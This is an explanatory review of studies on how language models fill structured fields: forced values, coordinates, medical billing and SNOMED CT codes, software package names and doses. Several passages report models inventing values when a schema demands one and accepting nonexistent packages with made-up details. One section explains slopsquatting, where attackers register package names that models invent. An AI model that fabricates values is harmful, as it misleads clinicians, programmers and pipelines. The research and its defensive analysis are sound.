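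The prompt for *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, includes rules for filling a mandatory field when the model can't find its value and the schema doesn't allow null. If the schema lists permitted values, the model should use the first one. For text, it should write "#" characters or, if the required pattern forbids those, other characters that fit. Under such rules, a missing diagnosis could become the first disease on the list, and a missing patient number could become 0000000.

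A missing value also differs from a "no". Zhong and colleagues told the model to return null when a note did not support a measurement, but "false" when it did not mention a yes-or-no risk factor. One note mentioned atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, but the model returned "false" for high cholesterol, so the patient's heart-risk score was 4 instead of 5. An "unknown" option might have shown that the answer was uncertain.

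A program can compare the uncertainty with the tolerance. If scales gave Ada Finch's weight to the nearest kilogram, the dose of 82 mg is uncertain by about 0.5 mg, well within the tolerance of 4.1 mg. If someone guessed the weight to within 10 kg, the dose is uncertain by 10 mg, which exceeds the tolerance, and the nurse should weigh her first. A computed value should take the weakest status among its inputs, so a dose based on a guessed weight is "estimated".

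Programs should round only after the last calculation. For coordinates, a reasonable rule is to round to the first decimal place whose step is smaller than the uncertainty. With an uncertainty of 20 m, that is the fourth decimal, which has a step of 11 m in latitude. Doses need a second rounding, to an amount the nurse can give. Rounding 82 mg to an 80 mg syringe changes the dose by 2.4%, which is within the tolerance.

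This kind of schema cannot guarantee that the values are true. For example, the fragment above would accept a record with the status "unknown" and a dose of 500 mg. A separate program should reject contradictions like this, along with any value marked "found" that has no source passage.

### Tests of the "unknown" option

The experiments on "unknown" options did not use coordinates, doses or codes, but they show how differently models respond to such options. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave 13 models social media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in ordinary prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials. When a schema made the fields mandatory, it invented one in all 40 trials, and nine other models also reached 100%.

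Usman then allowed null or "insufficient_evidence" in every field. GPT-5.5 no longer invented anything, and Claude Opus 4.8 invented reactions in only 9% of trials. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still did so in 90%, and nine open-weight models did so in 60–100%. A nullable field therefore helps only if the model uses it. An instruction in the prompt is not a reliable substitute. When the fields were mandatory, telling six models not to infer people's feelings had no effect on four of them.

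The type of field also affected whether the model invented a value. In another test, GPT-5.5 read support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. It had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it invented one in all 20 trials. In the free-text field for a quotation, it never invented one and wrote that none was available. A fixed list leaves no room for such a disclaimer, so it needs an "unknown" option unless the answer is always available.

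In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight open-weight models to extract items from 558 real documents into lists with a minimum length. Many of the documents contained fewer items than the minimum. One email contained a single request, but the schema required three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, another sentence from the email and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

For documents with too few items, this is how often the models listed more items than there were, with minimums of three and five:

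| Schema | Lists with too many items |
|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% |
| Minimum in the prompt only | 55.4% |
| Minimum enforced by software | 90.1% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% |

The "N/A" option worked better in the simplest case, where the list required at least one item and the document contained none. There the models invented at least one item in 82.4% of outputs without the option and 30.0% with it. Barali and Paudel advise setting no minimum when the document determines the length of the list. They also warn against the common repair of having software return a short list to the model with the validation error. Among the lists that Qwen3.5-9B had to redo, this repair raised the share that were overlong from 10.0% to 69.0%.

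Requiring a source passage catches only some of these errors. When the prompt set a minimum number of items, about half of the extra items passed a check that their text occurred in the document, because they were real text from the document but the wrong kind of item. In the home-visit order, the same check would accept the hospital's phone number as a patient number if it had the right number of digits.

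Models can also overuse an "unknown" option. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which models that had chosen "Unknown" had to answer the same questions without that option. They got about 66% right, against 50% for random guessing, which is the score expected if they could answer about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. The option therefore prevented some correct answers, but without it about a third of the answers were wrong, which would be unacceptable for a dose. For at least 94.6% of these abstentions, the models' stated reason was that the question was unanswerable, so a model's explanation for a null is weak evidence.

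Barali and Paudel found a similar drawback when they told models to list whatever was available if there were too few items. On average, this instruction removed the effect of the minimum, but the models missed 24.3% of real items, compared with 17.0% without a minimum.

A designer therefore has to measure how often the model invents missing values and how often it returns null for values that are present. For the home-visit order, the designer could take 200 old notes and delete the weight from half of them. Any weight the model returns for those 100 notes is invented, and any null for the other 100 is a miss. Even if the model invents no weights in this test, the true rate could be about 3%, so a dose field needs a larger test.

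## How accurate model-written coordinates are

The home-visit order needs coordinates within 50 m of the address, while many ecological studies can use coordinates that are 10 km off. Coordinates that language models write from memory are often within 10 km, but they can be hundreds of metres off even for a famous monument. Accuracy also varies between regions, and a few very large errors can make averages misleading.

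### Countries, provinces and cities

The broadest test is GPSBench, with 57,800 questions in 17 tasks. Truong and colleagues based most of the questions on GeoNames, a public database of places, using cities with more than 15,000 people. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, without search or other tools.

In one task, the models had to name the city at a given pair of coordinates. Depending on the model, 59–97% of answers had the right country, 26–73% the right province and only 1–23% the right city. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at all three levels. A common mistake was to name a bigger city nearby. For a point in the Nigerian town of Emure-Ekiti, for example, GPT-4.1 named Akure, a state capital about 35 km away. A neighbouring city counted as wrong even if the point was close to the boundary.

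Pipelines more often have to convert a name to coordinates. Given a city's name and one coordinate, the GPSBench models supplied the other to within a tenth of a degree only 8.3% of the time on average, and even Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 12.4% of the time. Ambiguous names probably explain some of the failures. For example, one question gave San Diego a latitude of 10.33384 degrees, but the Californian city is at nearly 33 degrees north, so the correct answer was the longitude of a much smaller San Diego.

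Decoupes and Guille, in *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, asked 29 models that anyone can download and run for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. The best, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, had a mean error of 87 km. A smaller Mistral model gave La Rochelle's position to the second, as 46°10′00″ N, 1°20′00″ W, but that point is about 14 km west of the town. Compressing the models to fit on cheaper hardware generally made their coordinates worse.

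### Why noise changed little

Truong and colleagues also shifted the points in the city-naming task by random amounts, with a standard deviation of up to 1 km in each direction. The largest setting moves a point by about 1.25 km on average, which typically changes the second decimal place and randomizes all the later ones. The model still named the correct city 6–9% of the time and the correct country 79–82% of the time.

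They conclude that the models have a general understanding of coordinates and did not memorise strings of digits. The result does count against memorised strings, because a model that knew Paris only as "48.8566, 2.3522" would fail once those digits changed. But many cities are several kilometres wide, so even a model that knew the map perfectly would often give the same answer after a shift of 1 km. The test therefore can't measure how finely a model distinguishes between points.

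The third and later decimals did not help the models get their correct answers. Together with the low scores for supplying a missing coordinate, this suggests that the models have little knowledge to base those decimals on when they write them.

### Differences between regions

On average, the models named the right city for 14.7% of points in North America, 11.0% in Western Europe, 4.5% in Africa and 2.6% in South Asia. Truong and colleagues attribute the gap to training text that links fewer coordinates to places outside the West. Crowding may also contribute, because it is easier to name a neighboring city by mistake where many cities are close together. Scores for calculating distances varied much less and did not follow the same pattern, so the gap seems to come from knowledge of places.

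In Xie and colleagues' test of 5,000 plant specimens, the best models' median errors were mostly within 5 km in the United States, Western Europe, southern Africa, Southeast Asia and Australia. Within countries, the models did worse in remote areas such as the Rocky Mountains and central Australia. Their accuracy rose with an index of human activity that includes population, buildings and roads. A national average can therefore hide poor results in the countryside, so a designer should test a model on the kinds of places the pipeline will handle.

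### Calculation and recall

A model can be excellent at calculating with coordinates but recall very few of them. On GPSBench, Qwen3-235B scored 99.5% at calculating the distance between two given points but named only 2.8% of the cities. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on distances and at most 12.9% on cities (two of the paper's tables give different scores). Correctly calculating the distance from Tokyo to Sydney from given coordinates is therefore no evidence that a model could have supplied those coordinates.

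Models are also much worse at some calculations than others. GPT-5.1 scored only 43.4% on calculating the area of a polygon. GPT-4.1 converted the position of Ngong, a town in Kenya, to UTM, a grid system that gives positions in metres. It wrote a north–south value of 985,045 m instead of 9,850,361 m, an error that would put the town in Antarctica.

More reasoning does not seem to improve recall much. Mioduski found that o3's mean error on the colonial land grants was 24.8 km with little reasoning and 23.8 km with a lot, and Xie and colleagues found no significant gain from reasoning models. Truong and colleagues turned reasoning down or off for most models, which may have lowered the models' scores, but these results suggest any effect was small.

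### Old land grants

The case for model-written coordinates is strongest for descriptions that ordinary software handles badly. Mioduski used Virginia land grants from 1695–1732, in which a typical description mentions "the Nottoway Path" and "Hercules Flood". The reference points for the 43 test cases came from a nonprofit's reconstruction of the boundaries.

| Method | Median error | Mean error | Within 10 km |
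|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 14.3 km | 23.4 km | 30.2% |
| GPT-4o | 25.0 km | 27.9 km | 16.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.4 km | 28.5 km | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with a geocoder | 34.2 km | 37.2 km | 16.3% |
| o4-mini | 27.4 km | 41.6 km | 7.0% |
| o4-mini with a geocoder | 33.6 km | 37.6 km | 14.0% |
| Hired mapping analyst | 60.2 km | 71.4 km | 4.7% |
| Older place-name software (Stanford NER) | 59.5 km | 79.0 km | 7.0% |

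Combining five o3 answers reduced the mean error to 19.2 km. All the models were more accurate than the analyst, but the analyst was a weak benchmark. One freelancer spent six hours building and running an automated procedure for all 43 grants. Mioduski describes the freelancer's result as a practical lower bound for professional work. An expert who studied each grant with old maps might have done far better.

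The geocoder made GPT-4.1 less accurate. It lowered o4-mini's mean error but raised its median. Mioduski did not report a score for o3 with the geocoder because he dropped that combination after early tests, in which different models' outputs were largely identical. The geocoder worked well for some grants, and for one it reduced the error from 9 km to 1.5 km. But it is designed for modern names, and when its first result was wrong, the model often averaged that point into its answer. These results are therefore weak evidence about how well geocoders work for modern addresses.

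### Plant specimens

Xie and colleagues used labels from plants whose collectors had recorded the location by GPS. Each model received the country, state, county and a description of the site, and had to reply with two numbers and no explanation. Nine people with experience of specimen records also located 100 of the sites using Google Maps or Google Earth. These are the results for those 100, without the largest 5% of errors for each method:

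| Method | Median error | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.4 km | 8.3 km |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 km | 17.1 km |
| o1-preview | 9.7 km | 13.9 km |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 km | 17.5 km |
| GEOLocate, software for locating specimens | 14.3 km | 98.2 km |
| Centre of the county | 17.9 km | 30.0 km |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 km | 57.0 km |

The people's median error was little more than a third of GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues still describe the best models as near human level, because a statistical test found no significant difference between them and the people. With 95 records, the test could have missed a real difference. The people also had a map, so the comparison does not test recall alone.

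Guessing the county's centre is a useful baseline because it requires no knowledge of the site beyond its county. GPT-4o's median error was roughly half that of the baseline, but GPT-4o-mini did much worse than the baseline.

People can also decide that a description is too vague to locate, but Xie and colleagues warn that models typically return coordinates even when the description makes no sense.

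### What a median hides

GEOLocate had a lower median error than using the county's centre, but its mean error was more than three times as high. The largest errors can grow without changing the median, so someone who compared only medians would choose GEOLocate and get some points hundreds of kilometres off.

These means leave out the largest errors. On the full set of 5,000 specimens, GPT-4o's mean error was 17.8 km after the largest 5% of errors (250 records) were removed. If the removed errors averaged 1,000 km, the mean for all 5,000 would be about 67 km, while the median would be only slightly above the published 9.7 km. A pipeline can't remove the worst 5% of its coordinates, because it has no way to identify them.

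The land-grant results include every case. Even the best models were occasionally off by more than 100 km. For grants described only by neighbours' names and local paths, the median error was above 70 km. A pipeline could treat vague descriptions like these as a warning sign before it accepts a coordinate.

### How errors reach hundreds of kilometres

Some of the largest errors occur when a model gives accurate coordinates for the wrong place. GeoNames lists 34 places called Springfield and 847 city names that occur at least four times. If the text doesn't make clear which place a name refers to, a model may choose the best-known one and write its coordinates. The error is then the distance between the two places, even if the model can give accurate coordinates for both.

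In one GPSBench task, GPT-4.1 had to find the geographic outlier among five cities. The answer was Rye in Australia, but the model treated Rye as the English town, about 17,000 km away, and chose a Russian city. In another task, models had to match coordinates to one of four cities with the same name in different countries or regions, and they were right 99.5% of the time. Ambiguity is therefore much less of a problem when the input gives even a rough location, and a pipeline should pass the model any country or state it has.

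Text often gives only indirect clues to where a place is. In *Should We Ask an LLM?*, Welscher, Smith and colleagues asked nine open models for the country, state and county of 4,381 place names in news articles. The best scores were 0.99 for countries and 0.87 for counties, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missing answers. They warn that giving a geocoder a model's guess at the county may be worse than giving it only the country.

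The models missed Gori, a municipality in the country of Georgia, about 90% of the time. Under the scoring rules, a miss means that the model left the field empty, and a wrong name counts as a separate error. Welscher and colleagues suggest that the models confused the country with the American state, but the models may have declined to answer, which is safer for a pipeline than confidently placing Gori in the American state.

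Software that measures errors can have the same problem. *GeoContext* (2026), a study of models that locate photographs, describes a scoring program that looked up the place names in the models' answers. When the program fell back on the most widely linked place with a given name, it recorded an error of 16,609 km for one answer that nobody could verify.

Small notation errors can also move a point a long way. Decoupes and Guille found that some Mistral and Llama models failed to write negative longitudes, which put towns west of the Greenwich meridian east of it. For Brest, at about 4.5 degrees west, dropping the minus sign moves the point about 660 km. GPT-4.1 once converted a position in Somalia correctly to degrees, minutes and seconds but swapped the letters N and E. A program that followed the letters would place the point in southern France, about 6,000 km away.

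Parsers can introduce errors too. Unusual characters in some smaller models' answers caused Decoupes and Guille's program to cut coordinates to whole degrees, which can move a point by more than 100 km. All these mistakes can produce values that fall within the schema's limits of 90 degrees for latitude and 180 degrees for longitude.

### Landmarks and mountains

Models often put famous places too close to other famous places, even though these should be the easiest to recall. Abbasi and colleagues suggest this is why both models placed St. Anne's Column in Innsbruck too far north, where several better-known landmarks stand.

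Löw and Krisp (2025), in *Right and wrong*, found a similar pattern when they asked ChatGPT for tourist sights in ten European cities. The mean error was about 1.3 km, and in seven of the cities the points were on average closer to the centre than the real sights. In Leeds, the real sights averaged 3.4 km from the centre and ChatGPT's points only 0.7 km. The mean error there was 3.3 km, so using the city centre's coordinates for every sight would have been about as accurate. These figures cover only sights that the researchers could find in a map database, which for Leeds meant 6 of the 10 that ChatGPT listed.

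Abbasi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the elevation of 840 points across Austria. GPT-4o's answers were 114 m too low on average and Gemini's were 44 m too low. Gemini's smaller average error is misleading because its errors varied more, and large ones in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The typical error, counting both offset and scatter, was about 360 m for GPT-4o and 400 m for Gemini, and the largest errors were about 1,300 m and 1,800 m respectively.

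Some of this scatter comes from the comparison itself. The models had to give the elevation at a point, but the reference was the median elevation over a 10 km grid. In the Alps, the two can differ by hundreds of metres.

### Newer models and suitable uses

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models are probably more accurate. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026), a method based on a language model estimated locations for all 365 place names and was off by more than 161 km for only two. A probabilistic method did equally well by that measure.

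Extra training can also help. Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models*, trained a model on specimen records from several regions. On average, 65% of its answers were within 10 km. It did best on New York state, with 85% within 10 km and 67% within 1 km. Wijegunarathna, Stock and Jones gave a model a map along with the description, and its average error on a small set of specimens was about 1 km. A map reduces the need for recall because the model can read the position of a river or road from it.

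The most recent results come from *GeoGuesser Bench* (2026), which tested 23 models, including Claude Fable 5, on identifying locations from images. The five strongest named the right country in 81.5–88.9% of cases and the right street in 27.3–45.5%. Accuracy again fell sharply as the answers became more specific, although recognising a street from images is a different task from recalling its coordinates.

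Rough coordinates can be useful for old specimens and land grants, which often have no coordinates otherwise. Xie and colleagues estimate that locating about 500,000 specimens at the University of North Carolina would take 3.3 years and cost $0.8 million by hand, but would take about five days and cost about $500 with GPT-4o. The results could support maps with a resolution of 10 km or coarser, if each point has an error radius and users can tolerate some very large errors.

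Street addresses need far greater accuracy. *LimoBench* (2026), a test of practical map questions, counts a coordinate as correct only within 50 m, the same limit as for the nurse's visit. GPT-4o's typical error for St. Anne's Column was 268 m, more than five times that limit. An ordinary house also appears in far less training text than a well-known monument.

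## How often codes and identifiers are invented or wrong

A nearly correct identifier is useless, so researchers test models mainly by counting wrong codes instead of measuring how far off each one is. They also count how many of the wrong codes don't exist.

### Codes from official descriptions

The simplest test gives a model the official description of a code and asks for the code. Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, did this with about 27,000 billing codes from a New York hospital group. The best model, GPT-4, exactly reproduced 33.9% of the codes in ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes that includes E11.9. Its answers for three code systems break down like this:

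| Code system | Exactly right | Real code, but wrong | Does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9-CM (older diagnosis codes) | 46% | 52% | 2% |
| ICD-10-CM (current diagnosis codes) | 34% | 54% | 12% |
| CPT (procedure codes) | 50% | 47% | 3% |

In all three systems, most of the wrong codes were real codes, so a check against the registry would not have caught them. Two physicians reviewed a sample and judged that 5 of GPT-4's 46 wrong ICD-10-CM codes meant the same as the right ones.

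The 33.9% figure gives every code equal weight, including those the hospitals hardly ever use. In a sample of 200 ICD-10-CM codes weighted by use, GPT-4 got 75.5% exactly right. A pipeline mostly handles common codes, so its accuracy on this task would be closer to the higher figure. But real notes rarely use the official wording, which makes the task harder.

GPT-4's errors in ICD-10-CM codes most often began after the first three characters, which give the general category, such as E11. The model often got the category right but filled in the later, more detailed characters without a sound basis, much as it writes a latitude with a few correct digits followed by arbitrary ones.

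For nearly all the models, the wrong procedure code they repeated most was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins, and Soroush and colleagues could find no pattern that explained it. A code that turns up unusually often in a pipeline's output may therefore be a default, like MaxMind's point in Kansas.

The share of wrong codes that don't exist varies greatly between coding systems. For GPT-4 it was 2.9% in ICD-9-CM, 6.1% in CPT and 18.5% in ICD-10-CM. *Assessing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Generating International Classification of Diseases Billing Codes* (Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested 100 codes from ICD-10-PCS, which uses seven characters to describe a hospital procedure. GPT-4 got none right, and 61% of its answers did not exist. Longer codes probably leave more combinations unused, so a wrong guess is less likely to match a real code. Checking whether a value exists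 catches many errors in a system like ICD-10-PCS, but far fewer in a field such as a phone number, where a large share of the possible values are in use.

Asking a model whether a code exists is a poor substitute for looking it up. Lee and Lindsey (2024), in *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, mixed fake diagnosis codes with real ones and told eight models to describe only the real ones. GPT-4 skipped about a third of the fakes, and the other seven models skipped none. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested are old and the test seems to have included only 11 fakes, judging by the scores.

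### Coding hospital summaries

Newer models still invent codes when they write them from memory. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNOMED CT, the dictionary of clinical terms that the home-visit order uses. Their dataset has 272 discharge summaries, which hospitals write when a patient leaves. They scored the models on 68 of these, with 24,087 labelled passages such as "hypertension" or a blood result. They tried four set-ups:

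- **Given passages:** The model receives the summary and the correct passages, 50 at a time, and only has to write a code for each.
- **Positions:** The model receives only the summary. It has to find the passages, count characters to say where each one starts and ends, and write the codes.
- **Quotations:** The model quotes each passage, says which occurrence it means and writes the code. A program then works out the position.
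- **Retrieval:** The model quotes the passages without writing codes. A program finds the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model picks one.

This is how many of the codes did not exist, first as a share of all codes and then as a share of distinct codes:

| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given passages | 14.3% / 38.2% | 13.6% / 34.5% | 19.3% / 52.5% |
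| Positions | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 18.8% / 55.0% |
| Quotations | 13.6% / 28.3% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 17.8% / 34.5% |
| Retrieval | 0% / 0% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

Without retrieval, 11–19% of the codes the models wrote did not exist. When each distinct code is counted once, the share rises to 19–55%, because the models repeated some real codes many times but wrote most invented ones only once or a few times. Many real codes also appeared rarely, so a pipeline can't identify invented codes by how seldom they appear.

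All three models invented more codes when they were given the correct passages than when they chose their own quotations. A model that chooses its own passages can skip the ones it can't code, but the prompt with given passages required a numeric code for every one, with no option to decline. The prompt for the positions set-up let a model write nine zeros for an unknown code, but 12–19% of the codes still did not exist.

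### What an existence check leaves behind

The set-up with given passages also shows how many of the existing codes were right. For every 1,000 codes that each model wrote, the results were:

| Model | Do not exist | Right | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 143 | 298 | 559 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 136 | 453 | 411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 193 | 388 | 419 |

Suppose a pipeline rejects only the codes that are missing from the registry. With GPT-5.2, it would accept 857 of the 1,000 codes, and 559 of those would be wrong, a selective risk of 65%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the selective risk would be 48%.

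The counts of nonexistent codes are solid, because anyone with the registry can repeat them. The split between right and wrong codes depends on labels that are open to question. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, a company that sells a competing coding system, which they used to relabel the summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed 13% of the new labels, including some good ones. The rest took priority over the original labels wherever the two overlapped. Emtelligent's system then scored 88% on the same task, a comparison that Born and colleagues acknowledge is unfair.

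The relabelling also changed which answers count as right. For "AnGap", a blood result, the original label was 25469001 (anion gap measurement) and the new one is 271057005 (serum anion gap measurement), so a model that wrote the original code would now be marked wrong. Some of the 559 codes are probably defensible choices like this one, but they could still cause trouble in a pipeline, because a program that matches records by code would treat the two codes as different tests.

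### Retired, foreign and malformed codes

SNOMED CT had retired 3.6–4.7% of the distinct codes written without retrieval. The registry still lists retired codes and marks them as inactive, so a program that checks only whether a code is listed will accept them. Born and colleagues point out that codes often appear in training text without any indication of which release they came from, which makes it hard for a model to learn which ones are current.

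Other codes came from the wrong edition. Countries and organisations can add their own codes to SNOMED CT in supplements called extensions. Each model used codes from 2 to 10 extensions, depending on the set-up. When given passages, Claude Opus 4.6 mixed codes from Britain's National Health Service with codes from Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Such codes are well formed and refer to real concepts, but the receiving hospital's software may not recognise them. Amazon's specialised coding service, Comprehend Medical, also had this problem. It invented no codes but drew on 14 extensions.

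Short laboratory abbreviations led to the most invented codes, especially MCV, MCH, MCHC and RDW, which describe red blood cells. The Claude models tended to write numbers that looked like SNOMED CT codes or had once been valid ones. GPT-5.2 often switched to LOINC, a separate code system for laboratory tests. For MCV, the average size of the cells, it sometimes wrote the correct LOINC code, 787-2, and sometimes 33728-7, the code for the largest dimension of a tumour.

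A shortage of suitable codes doesn't explain these failures. Born and colleagues examined the 100 passages with the most invented codes for each model and set-up. When the models had chosen the passages themselves, 50–81% of these passages matched one that had a valid code in the labelled data.

Nearly all the invented codes broke SNOMED CT's format rules. The last digit of each code is a check digit, which a program can compute from the other digits, and in most set-ups it was wrong in more than 99% of invented codes. Random last digits would be wrong about 90% of the time. The higher rate may be because many invented codes are real codes with a single digit changed, an error that check digits are designed to catch.

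The paper's conclusion puts the malformed share of nonexistent codes at roughly one third, but its tables imply 96–99%. For example, when GPT-5.2 had the correct passages, 38.2% of its distinct codes did not exist and 36.9% were malformed. The "one third" may be the share of *all* distinct codes that were malformed, which averages 36% across the set-ups without retrieval. The tables are the better guide for designers. They suggest that a format check would catch almost every invented SNOMED CT code even without access to the registry, though it would miss all 559 codes that are valid but wrong.

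### Retrieval and its puzzling scores

With retrieval, the models invented almost no codes because they only had to copy one of five real ones. GPT-5.2 invented none, and each Claude model invented one. But F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the labelled items that it finds), fell from 44–61% with quotations to 19–23% with retrieval.

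The lists of candidates may explain part of the fall. To choose five candidates, the program converted each quoted passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared this with the embeddings of the official concept names. A bare "Plt" has little in common with the official name of a platelet count, and the model can't choose the right concept if it isn't among the candidates. Born and colleagues kept the number of candidates fixed and did not try to optimise the search.

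However, another score rose from 5–9% with quotations to 12–15% with retrieval. It measures how well the characters of text that a model assigns to each concept overlap with the labelled ones, and it weights rare and common concepts equally. A version that gives partial credit for related concepts rose from 17–27% to 41–45%. Retrieval may therefore have helped with rare concepts and hurt with common ones.

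The F1 scores may also be misleading. With quotations, GPT-5.2 had a precision of 72%, even though it got only 30% of the codes right when it had the correct passages. It may have chosen passages that were easy to code, but a gap this large suggests that the score partly measures whether the model found a passage, regardless of the code it gave. If so, the fall in F1 is not good evidence that retrieval makes the codes worse.

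Models did better in other tests that supplied them with information. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, 33 models received search results and chose codes from the International Classification of Primary Care, a much smaller system than SNOMED CT. Of the 33, 28 reached an F1 above 0.8, and most invented almost no codes. The models rarely declined to choose, though, and one selected a code for an unintelligible expression. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, GPT-5 got between 44 and 86 codes out of 100 right, depending on the context it received. A low score with one retrieval design therefore doesn't rule out better results with another.

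### Whether rare codes fail more often

Born and colleagues found almost no relationship between how common a concept is and how often models invented a code for it, though models should do worse on rare codes if they learn codes from text. The correlation was about −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship. They estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries.

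*Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B could give the codes for 18,988 terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a dictionary of signs and symptoms, and 4,023 terms for parts of cells in the Gene Ontology. GPT-4o gave the right code for 8.8% of the symptom terms and 17.8% of the cell terms. About 40% of the symptom terms and half of the cell terms had never been used to describe a disease or a protein in the standard databases, and only 0.3–0.4% of the answers for these unused terms were right.

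Several differences could reconcile the two results:

- **What they measured:** Born and colleagues looked at whether a code exists, and Hier and colleagues at whether it is right. A model that writes a real but wrong code for a rare disease fails only the stricter test.
- **Which terms they included:** Every concept in the discharge summaries was in use, so that test had few of the neglected terms on which models fail most.
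- **What they counted:** Doctors write "MCV" constantly, but they don't write its SNOMED CT code beside it. A concept can be common in hospital notes while its code is rare in the text that models learn from.

The last difference probably matters. *From memorization to generalization* (Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) found that the frequency of a code in published articles predicted success more consistently than the frequency of the term. Soroush and colleagues did find that models were more accurate on codes that appear often in hospital records, but those were billing codes, which are also common in public documents.

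Accuracy also depends on the form of the code. Each human gene has a symbol that resembles its name, such as TP53 for tumor protein p53, and an arbitrary registry number, in this case HGNC:11998. Pericharla and colleagues gave GPT-4o the names of 1,200 genes, and it wrote the correct symbol for 98.7% of them but the correct number for only 8.5%. A model that writes meaningful codes correctly may therefore still get arbitrary ones wrong.

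Extra training did little to fix this. Pericharla and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the codes of 600 symptom terms. It then got about a fifth of those codes right, and almost none of the codes for 600 terms it had not been trained on.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code with unique names in a public registry. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 programming answers from five of the year's leading models and checked the package names in them against both registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the names did not exist, about the same share as for commercial models in 2024.

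An earlier version of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five models, but 26 of them were correct. In Python, the name a program imports can differ from the package's name in the registry. For example, a program imports "yaml" from a package called PyYAML. A live check of the registries brought the total to 104.

Invented package names are dangerous because anyone can register them. An attacker can ask models common programming questions, note which false names keep coming up, and publish malicious code under one of them. When a programmer or automated assistant installs the package a model recommended, the computer downloads the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. The 104 names that all five models invented make the attack easier, since registering one of them could affect users of every model.

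At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed. After Churilov's tests, someone also published malware under another invented name. This does not prove that the attackers got the names from language models, but the danger to users is the same either way.

An invented identifier becomes valid, but is still wrong, once someone registers it. An existence check that rejects a package name today may accept it tomorrow, after an attacker has published a package under that name. An invented name can also match an unrelated package by accident. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) reports that the model MiniMax-M2.7 recommended the package pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. The package exists, but it is a machine-learning tool from 2015 that has nothing to do with oscilloscopes.

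Dasu and colleagues also asked 17 open-weight models to write code using named packages that did not exist. For npm packages, the models treated the package as real in 94% of cases. Sixteen of the 17 did so for "dotenv-vault-lite". DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall error rate, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft.

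The rate depended on the registry and on how suspicious the name looked:

| Request | Models went along with it |
|---|---|
| Nonexistent npm package (JavaScript) | 94% |
| Nonexistent crates.io package (Rust) | 87% |
| Nonexistent PyPI module (Python) | 63% |
| Misspelled name of a real package | 14% |

Larger models were only somewhat better, and the five largest still accepted 87% of the false npm names. Failure rates also varied with wording. Across all the impossible requests in the study, models failed on 64% of those phrased as work on internal documentation, but on only 43–44% of those phrased as a learner's question or a casual one. Each request had only one phrasing, so differences between the tasks could explain part of this gap. If wording does affect failure rates, pipelines are at greater risk because they usually send models routine instructions.

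The 94% comes from only 12 requests, and none of the models was a leading commercial one. It also measures something different from Churilov's 3.6–5.0%, which is how often models make up a name themselves. If one model in a pipeline invents an identifier and passes it on, the next will probably accept it and may add convincing details that make the mistake harder to notice.

If a model invents a link to an unregistered web domain, an attacker could later register the domain and put their own page there. An invented phone number may already belong to a stranger, and a citation identifier with one wrong digit may point to a different paper.

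## How reliable model-written doses are

A dose depends on several other values, including the drug, the unit, the strength of the medicine and the patient's weight, and an error in any of them can make an exact-looking amount dangerous. This invented order for a child shows how the values fit together:

> Paracetamol 15 mg/kg every 6 hours, no more than 4 doses in 24 hours. Weight 12.4 kg. Give as syrup, 120 mg per 5 mL.

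The dose is 15 × 12.4 = 186 mg. Each millilitre of syrup contains 24 mg, so the volume is 186 ÷ 24 = 7.75 mL. A syringe marked in half millilitres can't measure that. The nearest marks, 7.5 mL and 8 mL, give 180 mg and 192 mg, each about 3% off. An error of 3% hardly matters here, but mistakes in the linked values have much larger effects:

| Value | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Someone enters the weight in pounds, 27.3, as kilograms | 410 mg, 2.2 times the dose |
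| Amount | The decimal point moves one place | 1,860 mg, 10 times the dose |
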